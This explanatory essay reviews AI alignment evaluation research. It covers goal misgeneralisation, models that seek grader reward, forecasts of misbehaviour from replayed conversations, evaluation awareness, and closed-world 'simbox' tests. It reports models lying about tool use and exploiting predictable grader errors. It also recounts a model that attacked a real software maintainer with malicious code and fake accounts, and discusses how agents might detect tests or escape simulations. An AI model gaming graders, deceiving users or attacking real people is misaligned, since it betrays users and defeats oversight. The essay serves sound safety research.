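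These assumptions matter a great deal, and the post describes some of them as unrealistic. In the toy model, for example, getting better at doing a task directly does not improve reward-seeking attempts at the same task. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on those direct skills, in which case also learning to seek reward would be wasted effort. Another suggested that motives tied to a particular situation might make the best strategies there easier to find. Readers also pointed out that arithmetic and abstract reasoning work across environments without being reward-seeking. The same is true of reading a user's request carefully and following it, so varied training could strengthen the intended behaviour too.

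Variety therefore helps only if some training task separates the intended goal from the wrong one. Moving the coin does this, because an agent that runs to the right then misses the reward. Such a task is much harder to devise for a model that seeks reward. An honest model and a reward-seeking model score equally well when the grader is right, and the reward-seeking model scores higher when the grader is wrong and it can predict the error. The honest model has an advantage only when the other mispredicts what the grader will reward, and further training tends to correct such mistakes. Højmark and colleagues conclude that widening the range of training tasks is not enough.

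So far, the argument for this is stronger than the evidence from large models. The o3 comparison followed a single training run over time, so it cannot isolate the effect of variety in the environments. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total computation, and then measure how strongly each copy favors what its grader rewards.

### How hard it is to identify a goal

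Researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, and several goals usually fit. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making that wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports the view that it had learned to go right.

During training, a component called the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the component that chooses actions learns from those estimates. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. The two components had apparently learned different goals, and neither was the intended one. Even "go right" only approximately describes the agent's goal. The agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so the coin must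 have had some influence on where it went.

Wrong goals and lost skills are also hard to tell apart. The agent may have run past the coin because it had never learned to recognise one away from a wall, which would be a failure of skill. Similarly, the agent that chased the keys on display may have valued keys too highly or failed to distinguish a picture of a key from a real one. Under Shah's definition, one can test such cases by checking whether a little further training makes the agent pursue the intended goal. The experiment with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels does not settle this, because it involved training new agents instead of retraining the one that had failed. Shah and colleagues also call their definition of capability provisional, and it does not specify how quick the retraining has to be.

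Langosco's inequality is more exact but rarely usable. It requires a list of every goal the agent might have and a prior probability for each. That is possible on a small grid where each goal is a square, but the researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

Højmark and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by measuring only how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their method cannot distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. They matched the two sets of documents in length and structure, but concede that an unnoticed difference might still favour one party.

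A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide. In the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Measurements inside the network can reveal some of what the written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

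Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When researchers openly stated the conflict between grader and user in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote its program in the style the user preferred. This choice could reflect loyalty to the user or an attempt to please whoever was running the test. According to OpenAI, such evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

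## Testing a trained model on real-world data

When a model recognises a test, as GPT-5.5 did, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do in ordinary work. Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on questions written by people, generated by other models, or taken from past conversations chosen because they are difficult. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) argues that such collections miss many situations that arise in real use and misrepresent how often failures will occur. Models can also often recognise these questions as tests.

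A test can be broader than training in several ways. Its cases can come from a new source, such as real users, whose requests don't reflect the training designers' assumptions. They can cover more kinds of use, since testing a model on a thousand medical questions doesn't show how it edits files. They can be numerous enough to catch a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. They can also look so much like real use that the model has no reason to behave differently during the test. Few tests do well on all four. For example, questions to a historical language model about events after its cutoff are new cases, but they may look nothing like the requests people make of a real product.

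### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a model has the same chance p of failing in every conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

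After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. After a million, it is 0.0003%, or 3 in a million. For a product that handles 100 million conversations a day, the first bound allows up to 300,000 failures a day and the second up to 300, though the true number could be zero in both cases.

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten in that time. A developer would need roughly 30 million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

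The calculation is valid only if the conversations are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests and rephrases each one ten times. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 conversations amount to only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. Use of the model also has to stay the same. News events, new features and the time of year all affect what people ask for, and a bound based on last month's conversations doesn't cover requests that nobody made last month. Finally, the failures have to be detected. If a grader misses half of them at random, the upper bound doubles.

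Williams and colleagues allowed for some of this when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there could be up to ten new kinds. They could therefore count on finding a new kind only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, or 20 in 700,000. That is nearly seven times the rate given by the simple formula.

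A developer can search for rarer failures by testing extra conversations of the kinds likely to cause them, then correcting for how common those conversations are in real use. If risky requests make up one conversation in 1,000, and a model fails on 2 out of 10,000 such requests, these requests account for about 2 failures per 10 million conversations. The developer still has to know which requests are risky, and old conversations may contain no examples if the danger comes from an ability that earlier products lacked.

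### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which takes test cases from conversations that users had with an earlier model. Suppose someone asked for a recipe, received one, and then asked how to halve it. The researchers keep the conversation through the second question, delete the old model's answer, and have the new model answer.

They do this for a large random sample of conversations. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. The researchers then fix the instructions for a grading model, which checks each answer for every known kind, and calculate:

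forecast rate = answers that the grader marks as failures ÷ all new answers

If the company releases the model, the researchers grade its real conversations the same way and compare the two rates to check whether the test's forecast was right.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information. The sample excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate speech, and deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

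The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first examined whether deployment simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing collection of challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. This collection covers only forbidden content. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

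Those 13 cases come from three releases, and only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and the challenging prompts in 2 of 4. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so gave no direction of change. Deployment simulation's lead is much narrower when smaller changes are included. It was then right in 20 of 27 cases, and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

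Predicting the actual rates was harder. The researchers measured the error as a ratio:

error factor = larger of the forecast and real rates ÷ smaller of the two

The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 answers. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error factor | Error factor if nothing changes |
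|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat the assumption of no change. It did so in 11 of the 20 categories but was slightly worse on average. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The method therefore seems most useful in categories where a new model behaves differently, but a developer can't know beforehand which those will be.

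Across all three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, and the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a forecaster who knew only which categories were common would get a fairly high correlation, because the rates differ so widely. In GPT-5.4's answers, for example, fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism.

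Calculator hacking has the largest error in the table, but it is also the only new misbehaviour the method has found. A model that does this uses its web browser tool for arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found it, which means the audit would have warned them before release. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over this period, so the audit has passed only one such test, on a fairly common behaviour.

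To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 again answer messages from its own real conversations. Because the model and the kind of requests were the same, any large difference from its real failure rate had to come from the replay. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the real product, and they have since corrected it.

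Changes in what users asked for caused less error, but they still mattered. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' requests don't account for all of this variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations in future.

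### Conversations that involve tools

Replay is much harder when the model is an agent. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on files, websites and other services that have changed since the original conversation. Recreating all of them is often infeasible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. The company tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with Codex, its programming agent. The imitating model could consult the original session, so it could return the same result if the new agent issued the same command. It could also actually run many commands on a copy of the code from the time of the session, look up past tool results, and use read-only access to some network services.

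As a check, GPT-5.4 received a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

This is a good result for a difficult case, but the sessions came from the subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, and a stronger model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The original session also becomes less useful when the new agent takes a different approach. This is a serious limitation because the developer most wants to find new behaviour.

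### What outsiders can test

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in return for free use of older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic.

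The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Across three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, even though the WildChat conversations came from models that predated the behavior.

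The old conversations did not predict agents' behaviour well. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error factor for deceptive and similar behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0, and made the forecasts much worse for answers that concealed the model's uncertainty.

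Public conversations can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also warn that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out bias.

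### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. When this recognition changes the model's behavior, the test results no longer predict how it will behave after release.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness that it was being tested. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested. Finally, they searched it for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the model's work. The traditional tests included mathematics, programming, and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception or cheating.

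| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model reasons about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |

On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The traditional tests were often easy to spot because of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

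In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model normally has to continue conversations written partly by its predecessor, and the change of style might help it detect that it is being tested. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use.

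Replayed data is realistic because most of it is ordinary, but for the same reason it contains few opportunities for serious harm. A tester who wants to know whether an agent would attack someone usually has to construct the opportunity, which can reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

### Telling a model that its target is real

An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave researchers a rare real case to examine. In July 2026, while the institute was testing how well models could break into simulated networks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project run by someone with no connection to the test. It also created fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

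The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model from attacking. They took a summary of its progress just before the attack and added as many as 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a program without internet access simulated the outside world. The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

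With about four added details, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 details. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The models explicitly considered possible harm in only 11–57% of the attempts in which they attacked. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated.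 For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

These replays were simulations, so a model that doubted the added details was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The same problem affects the most encouraging result, which came from Claude Opus 5.5. It was the only model compared that did not show the gap, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped its newer models, but AISI cannot rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test.

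Evaluation awareness can therefore distort a result in either direction. A model that thinks someone is checking its ethics may behave better than in real use, while one that thinks its victims are imaginary may behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in the latter case as important evidence anyway. Mythos 5 was wrong about whether the people it attacked in July were real, and some models say they are in a simulation during real use. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

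### Testing the model and testing the product

The July test also differed from ordinary use in its setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that internet access was deliberately enabled and that the safeguards against cyberattacks in its generally released models were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but we can't use that figure to estimate how often a product with those safeguards would do so.

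Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn this into a general argument. They write the behaviour of a product as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is everything the developer builds around it (such as instructions, memory, tools and the screen the user sees), and C is the context, including who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision. A test of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

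Two medical products could use identical weights but handle a doctor's question about a drug interaction differently. One passes the question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. The second product may catch a danger that the first misses, but no test of the shared weights alone could distinguish the two products.

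The researchers also examined what 16 widely used tests measure. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its uncertainty or citing sources. Only one covered users' ability to steer how the model works, and only partly. The researchers chose these criteria from work on how people use computers, and they accept that criteria from AI safety research would have produced a different list of gaps.

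A small experiment tested whether the surrounding instructions change how well a model's answers support checking. Three models answered under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Coders who didn't know which instructions applied scored each answer from 0 to 2. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under every set. Llama 4 Scout changed little and did best as a plain chatbot. A developer therefore can't assume that instructions will affect one model the way they affected another. Testing GPT-4o under any one set would have correctly predicted its average under the other three, but a developer would have had to test all four to know that.

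One objection is that tests of models are easy to repeat and compare across companies, while every product is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers could agree on a few standard sets of instructions and tools and test every model with each. Another objection is that companies already monitor their finished products. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies mostly measure things like clicks, speed and completed tasks, which don't show whether a user could have spotted a wrong answer.

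Tests of models are still useful despite this argument, which deployment simulation partly answers. Sheahan and Carroll ran their replays with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses, so they measured the deployed system instead of the weights alone. But the users' messages in a replay are fixed, so researchers can count misleading answers without learning whether users would have noticed the mistake, asked again or acted on the advice. Those effects appear only in real use, which is one reason for a developer to release a product gradually.

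## Raising AI in closed artificial worlds to test its values

Replayed conversations rarely give a model the chance to do serious harm, and if a tester constructs such a chance, the model may recognize the test. One proposed solution is to raise an AI in an artificial world where it never learns what an AI test is, then watch how it treats others once it becomes powerful there. People have argued for such plans but not yet tried them, although experiments on narrower questions provide evidence about several of the steps.

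### The simbox

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) called a closed artificial world of this kind a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. He imagined a human-level AI that learns from experience much as a child does. In his view, what such an AI becomes depends on its objective, its design and, most of all, its experience. A developer who controls that experience can therefore limit what the AI is able to do.

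Agents would grow up in a historical or fantasy world with no modern technology and no words for computers or simulations. Cannell thinks even a brilliant mind would be harmless there. If Einstein had been raised in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, in which agents type their actions and read what happens. Later versions might resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would look like the real world.

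Magic would replace technology. Working out its rules is a hard problem that agents have practical reasons to solve, so it tests their intelligence as well as their values. Magic also lets the designers include counterparts of nuclear weapons and other dangerous inventions without simulating centuries of science.

At the end of the story, one agent gains enough power to decide the fate of its world. It can either give up its own life to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever at their expense. Panels of people score its conduct, but the scores never reach the agents, so they cannot learn to please the judges. Cannell also suggests running several worlds, copying the losing agents out at the end, and letting them choose which winner's world to live in.

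Agents in this design start out selfish, because seeking influence over the future drives them to learn. As they get better at predicting what others want, the design gradually replaces their aims with a weighted average of those wants. Switching too early could stunt their learning, or too late could produce a powerful selfish agent. Cannell expects to need many runs to get this right.

The developer would mainly carry the tested design and training method over to the real world. Most agents would live and die in the simbox, and the developer would then train a new agent of the same design outside it. Cannell would release a simbox agent only if its likely benefits were large enough compared with the risk.

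### An invented world for language models

In June 2026, ZZZZZZ, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, made a related proposal for leading language models in *We Should Train Frontier AIs on a Synthetic World, Not Ours*. ZZZZZZ points out that ordinary pretraining teaches a model that it is an AI in a laboratory, that people evaluate it, and that they can switch it off. With this knowledge, a model that wanted to escape or manipulate people would know how. The developer can then only train the model not to use what it knows.

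ZZZZZZ instead proposes having today's models write the text of an entire invented world, self-consistent but nothing like ours, and training the next model only on that text. When using the model for real work, the developer would put the few necessary facts in the prompt. Each new model would also help find and fix inconsistencies in the invented world before its successor trained on it.

The simbox is mainly for testing, and the agent that later does real work learns about the real world in the usual way. In the invented-world plan, the model trained in the artificial world does the real work, and its ignorance of the real world remains as a safeguard. According to ZZZZZZ, this should make an untrustworthy model safer to use but isn't expected to give it good values. Both plans also monitor the AI's thoughts to some extent, in case ignorance is not enough.

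### The argument for testing in a closed world

As a test of values, a closed world depends on four claims:

1. Developers must test an AI's values before they give it real power.
2. A closed world can present the AI with the same choice that real power would.
3. The AI will not know that anyone is testing it.
4. The values it shows there will carry over to the real world.

If all four are true, developers can fail as often as necessary without endangering anyone. Cannell compares this with nuclear weapons and cars, which engineers now test in simulations.

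Whether an AI needs such a test depends on how it learns. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) proves that, under its definitions, a method it calls "Learning from Data" does not produce strategic behaviour. A self-driving car built this way could still do harm indirectly, for example by causing social unrest. For systems that learn from experience, the paper discusses testing in a simulator. Today's agents learn by trial and error, so the proof offers little reassurance about them.

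McCluskey (2022), in *Blog post review*, likes much about the simbox but expects a human-like upbringing to produce an AI that acts on its own initiative more than he would want. He would give priority to building less independent systems, following Eric Drexler's plan for AI as a collection of services.

### Building a world rich enough for the test

Cannell argues that simboxes add little to the cost of development. If perfecting a design takes N training runs, the developer can do them all in simboxes and then do one more outside. He estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years (10¹⁶ per second for 10⁹ seconds). Simulating the world would take little computation compared with running the minds in it.

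This leaves out how hard it would be to produce the experience. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, and a closed world cannot import that text. Replacing it might mean simulating a whole society for long enough to write its own books. An agent that learned as efficiently as a person would need only a few decades of experience, but Cannell equates the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with about 5,000 years of it. He doubted that models of that type would lead to human-level AI in their existing form. But much of the progress since 2022 has come from models trained on enormous amounts of text, so the objection is stronger now than it was then.

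Existing models can write some of the missing text. *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that generated data can fill gaps in human writing and supply material people rarely produce, such as detailed records of reasoning. The invented-world plan relies on this, but ZZZZZZ still expects the plan to be very expensive and doubts that competing companies would choose it without outside pressure.

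McCluskey's biggest concern is whether developers would have enough computing power to simulate a sufficiently realistic society. The simulator can save computation by generating only what the agents observe, as video games do, but developers would still have to decide how many other characters the test needs. A small village would probably expose many kinds of psychopath, but it would not show how an agent treats outsiders.

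The apparent size of the world matters too. If the world offers little to gain, an agent may be less ambitious there than it would be in ours. If the world looks vast, an agent may try to use a planet's worth of computing power, which the simulator cannot supply. That could reveal the simulation or force it to stop.

The other characters also have to react as people would. A reader of McCluskey's review argued that this was a much greater obstacle than computing power and would require uploads (copies of human minds in software). Language models can now play human characters, which makes uploads seem less essential, but the imitation is imperfect. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending about a month trying to train simulated users on generated data. They eventually collected responses from real people because the generated ones were too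 different from real responses. If a simbox's villagers differ from people in similar ways, an agent's kindness to them is weaker evidence of how it would treat us.

### Keeping the agent unaware

Text written by a modern model may contain traces of the modern world. Models can sometimes identify an author from a few sentences, or a location from a nearly empty photograph of the sky, so a model might also reconstruct facts about real people from statistical patterns that no human reader would notice. ZZZZZZ proposes that each model find and remove such traces before the next one trains, but acknowledges that the margin for error is small and that failure would be disastrous for the plan.

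Historical language models such as talkie give some reason for pessimism, because they have leakage even though their makers could check publication dates. Generated text has no such dates, and the model that writes it has learned everything the text should leave out.

An intelligent agent might also notice that something is missing. If it knew all of physics except relativity, it would keep running into the observations that relativity explains. ZZZZZZ replies that this would happen in a copy of our world with a few facts removed, but that an inconsistency in a wholly invented world would not point to any fact about ours. ZZZZZZ still accepts that a superintelligence would eventually work out that its world was invented.

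In *That Alien Message*, a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, scientists study a sparse stream of data from outside their universe and work out theories of the physics behind it. In a 2010 discussion of an earlier version of his plan, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Cannell replied that the scientists in the story know they have received a message, whereas information would enter his world only while its designers were building it. Another participant objected that the design itself is information, and that a world that began with anything more complicated than a few simple laws would look as if somebody had made it.

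An agent could look for further clues that it is in a simulation by measuring how much computation its surroundings can perform, or by asking whether its world's history explains its own existence. McCluskey finds this far-fetched, since people don't fully understand their own origins either, and a magical history could explain the agent's. He also thinks the computer running a simbox would be too small to support a godlike intelligence. His reply is plausible for agents about as capable as people, but it means the test covers only such agents, and the values of a much more capable AI matter most.

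An agent that believes a god rewards kindness after death may be kind only to earn the reward, which would spoil the test even if the agent never guessed that its world is artificial. Cannell considers this a bigger problem than escape. He would design religions with no divine judgement, or with judgement based on rules unrelated to how agents treat others. He admits that belief in a judged afterlife has arisen repeatedly in human history, with Confucianism and some Greek philosophy as exceptions. In 2010 he had considered the opposite, a world in which a visible god promises heaven and threatens hell. That might make agents behave well, but it would conceal what they would do without the threat.

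McCluskey thinks Cannell overestimates how much AI will be like us when he worries about religion. Evaluation awareness in today's models is a more direct form of the problem. Their training text contains a great deal about AI and how people test it. A closed world would leave that text out, which is probably the strongest argument for the idea.

### From the closed world to the real one

Suppose an agent makes the generous choice and the developers release it. It then discovers that its world was artificial and that the developers deceived it and shut down earlier agents that failed the test. It might resent the developers or decide that it owes them nothing. It would also have to work out which of its old concepts still apply. Its good behaviour in the simbox is weak evidence of how it would react to this discovery, because it behaved well while it believed that the simbox was the only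 world.

Cannell's main plan avoids this shock by using the tested design to train a new agent on real information. But the new agent's upbringing differs from that of the agents that passed the test, and Cannell considers upbringing the most important influence on a mind. He argues for simboxes partly because a design can be safe inside one even if it would be completely unsafe when trained on the internet. If so, good results in a simbox are weaker evidence of how the same design will behave outside. The developer must therefore choose between releasing an agent that passed the test but still faces the shock and training a new one that has not been tested.

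The design might still carry over if its method of making other people's wants the agent's own aims worked however the agent was raised. The danger is goal misgeneralisation. Cannell's agents would consider themselves human, in a broad sense, and would live among others of their kind. "Help people" and "help those who are like me" would lead to the same choices in that world, but could lead to opposite choices in ours, where the AI would know that it differs from us. Tests in the simbox cannot show which aim an agent has, just as the early CoinRun levels could not show whether an agent was trying to reach the coin or the wall.

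McCluskey is also unsure that the altruism would be sincere. An AI that acquires human-like altruism may also acquire the human desire to look good. His example is a future in which people can upload their minds. An AI that mainly wanted to seem helpful could pass every easy test, then persuade people to accept flawed copies that looked like happy humans but lacked something essential.

Power in a simbox may also differ from power in reality. A magic potion can make an agent stronger, but making it much more intelligent would require a better learning method, which the operators may not have invented yet. The agent's mind would also typically run separately from the simulated physics, so the agent could not find and alter the machinery that produces its thoughts, as it could in reality. McCluskey thinks there is less than a 1% chance that an AI would improve itself explosively outside a simbox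 but not inside one. This is only his intuition, and he says the question deserves more thought if anyone adopts the plan.

### Usefulness, theft and suffering

A model that doesn't know about the real world is less useful. To design a faster computer chip, for example, it would have to know about existing factories, materials and software. Language models can use facts from the prompt, as the models with filtered biology data did, but every added fact reveals more of the world that the plan is meant to hide. ZZZZZZ suggests that a weaker AI that knows the real world could choose which concepts the stronger one needs for each task, but says this would be hard. A simbox avoids the problem if the agent that does the real work learns about the real world from the start.

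Theft is harder to deal with. Someone who stole the weights of a model trained in the invented world could tell the model about the real world and run it without any safeguards. The thief would have the model's capability without much of its protection, which comes from how the developer uses the weights. ZZZZZZ calls this the plan's most frightening weakness and describes even a working version as reckless, though possibly better than a pause in AI development.

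The simulated minds might also be able to suffer. Cannell's test needs agents that can lose, die and be at one another's mercy, and it becomes both more informative and more troubling as the victims become more lifelike. None of them could consent, because they would first have to be told about the test. One reader of his 2010 proposal described it as "putting an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain".

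Cannell suggests avoiding or faking some of the pain, and saving every agent of moral worth so that later generations can revive it. He thinks one such mind would need roughly 10 terabytes, which he estimates costs about $100 a year to store. Running a mind might eventually take 10 watts, which he prices at around $10 a year. Saving an agent makes its death less final but does not undo what it suffered in the simulation. Cannell gives more weight to the risk of human extinction than to this suffering, so his argument depends on the tests reducing that risk.

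### Testing a training process in many worlds

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the code that trains and aligns a model instead of any one model it produces. Kalai would run this code from the beginning in many simulated environments, each with its own generated training data and simulated inhabitants. The code might produce a language model in one environment and a chess player in another. A short program would then check whether the outcome counted as a failure, such as the AI taking control or helping someone kill everyone. Unlike a real-world test, each simulation could run until the long-term consequences were clear.

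This approach provides a guarantee if the developer draws the environments at random from a fixed collection. The calculation is the same as for test conversations, with whole environments in place of conversations. After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident that the process would fail in at most about 1% of new environments from the same collection. However, each trial requires a complete training run, and Kalai acknowledges that the method has to become much more efficient. *synthetic scalable oversight* describes a related method that needs less compute, in which researchers turn real problems into simplified graphs and train tiny models on them instead of training large ones. They have to assume that results from tiny models apply to large ones.

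The guarantee covers new environments drawn from the collection, but the real world is not drawn from it. Suppose that in 0.5% of the environments the AI can read about how people test AI, as it can in the real world, and that the process always fails in those environments. It would still pass 300 trials about 22% of the time. Its failure rate across the collection would be only 0.5%, well within the limit, but it would be certain to fail in the real world. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the same point about average-case guarantees in general, which hold only if deployment has the same distribution as training.

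A simple bound shows what the developer would need to know:

chance of failure in reality ≤ C × failure rate across the collection

Here C is the largest factor by which any kind of environment is more likely in reality than in the collection. In the example, C is 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200, so the bound is 200 × 0.5% = 100%, which offers no protection. If the collection contains nothing like the real world, C is infinite.

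*Learning with Simulators* (2026) offers a theoretical way to cover more possibilities by constructing a single simulator that, in a certain sense, dominates every process a computer could sample from efficiently. But its results concern learning to predict, not values, and they assume that the simulator is close to the real process. A simulator that covers everything may also give the real world so little weight that C is too large for the bound to be useful.

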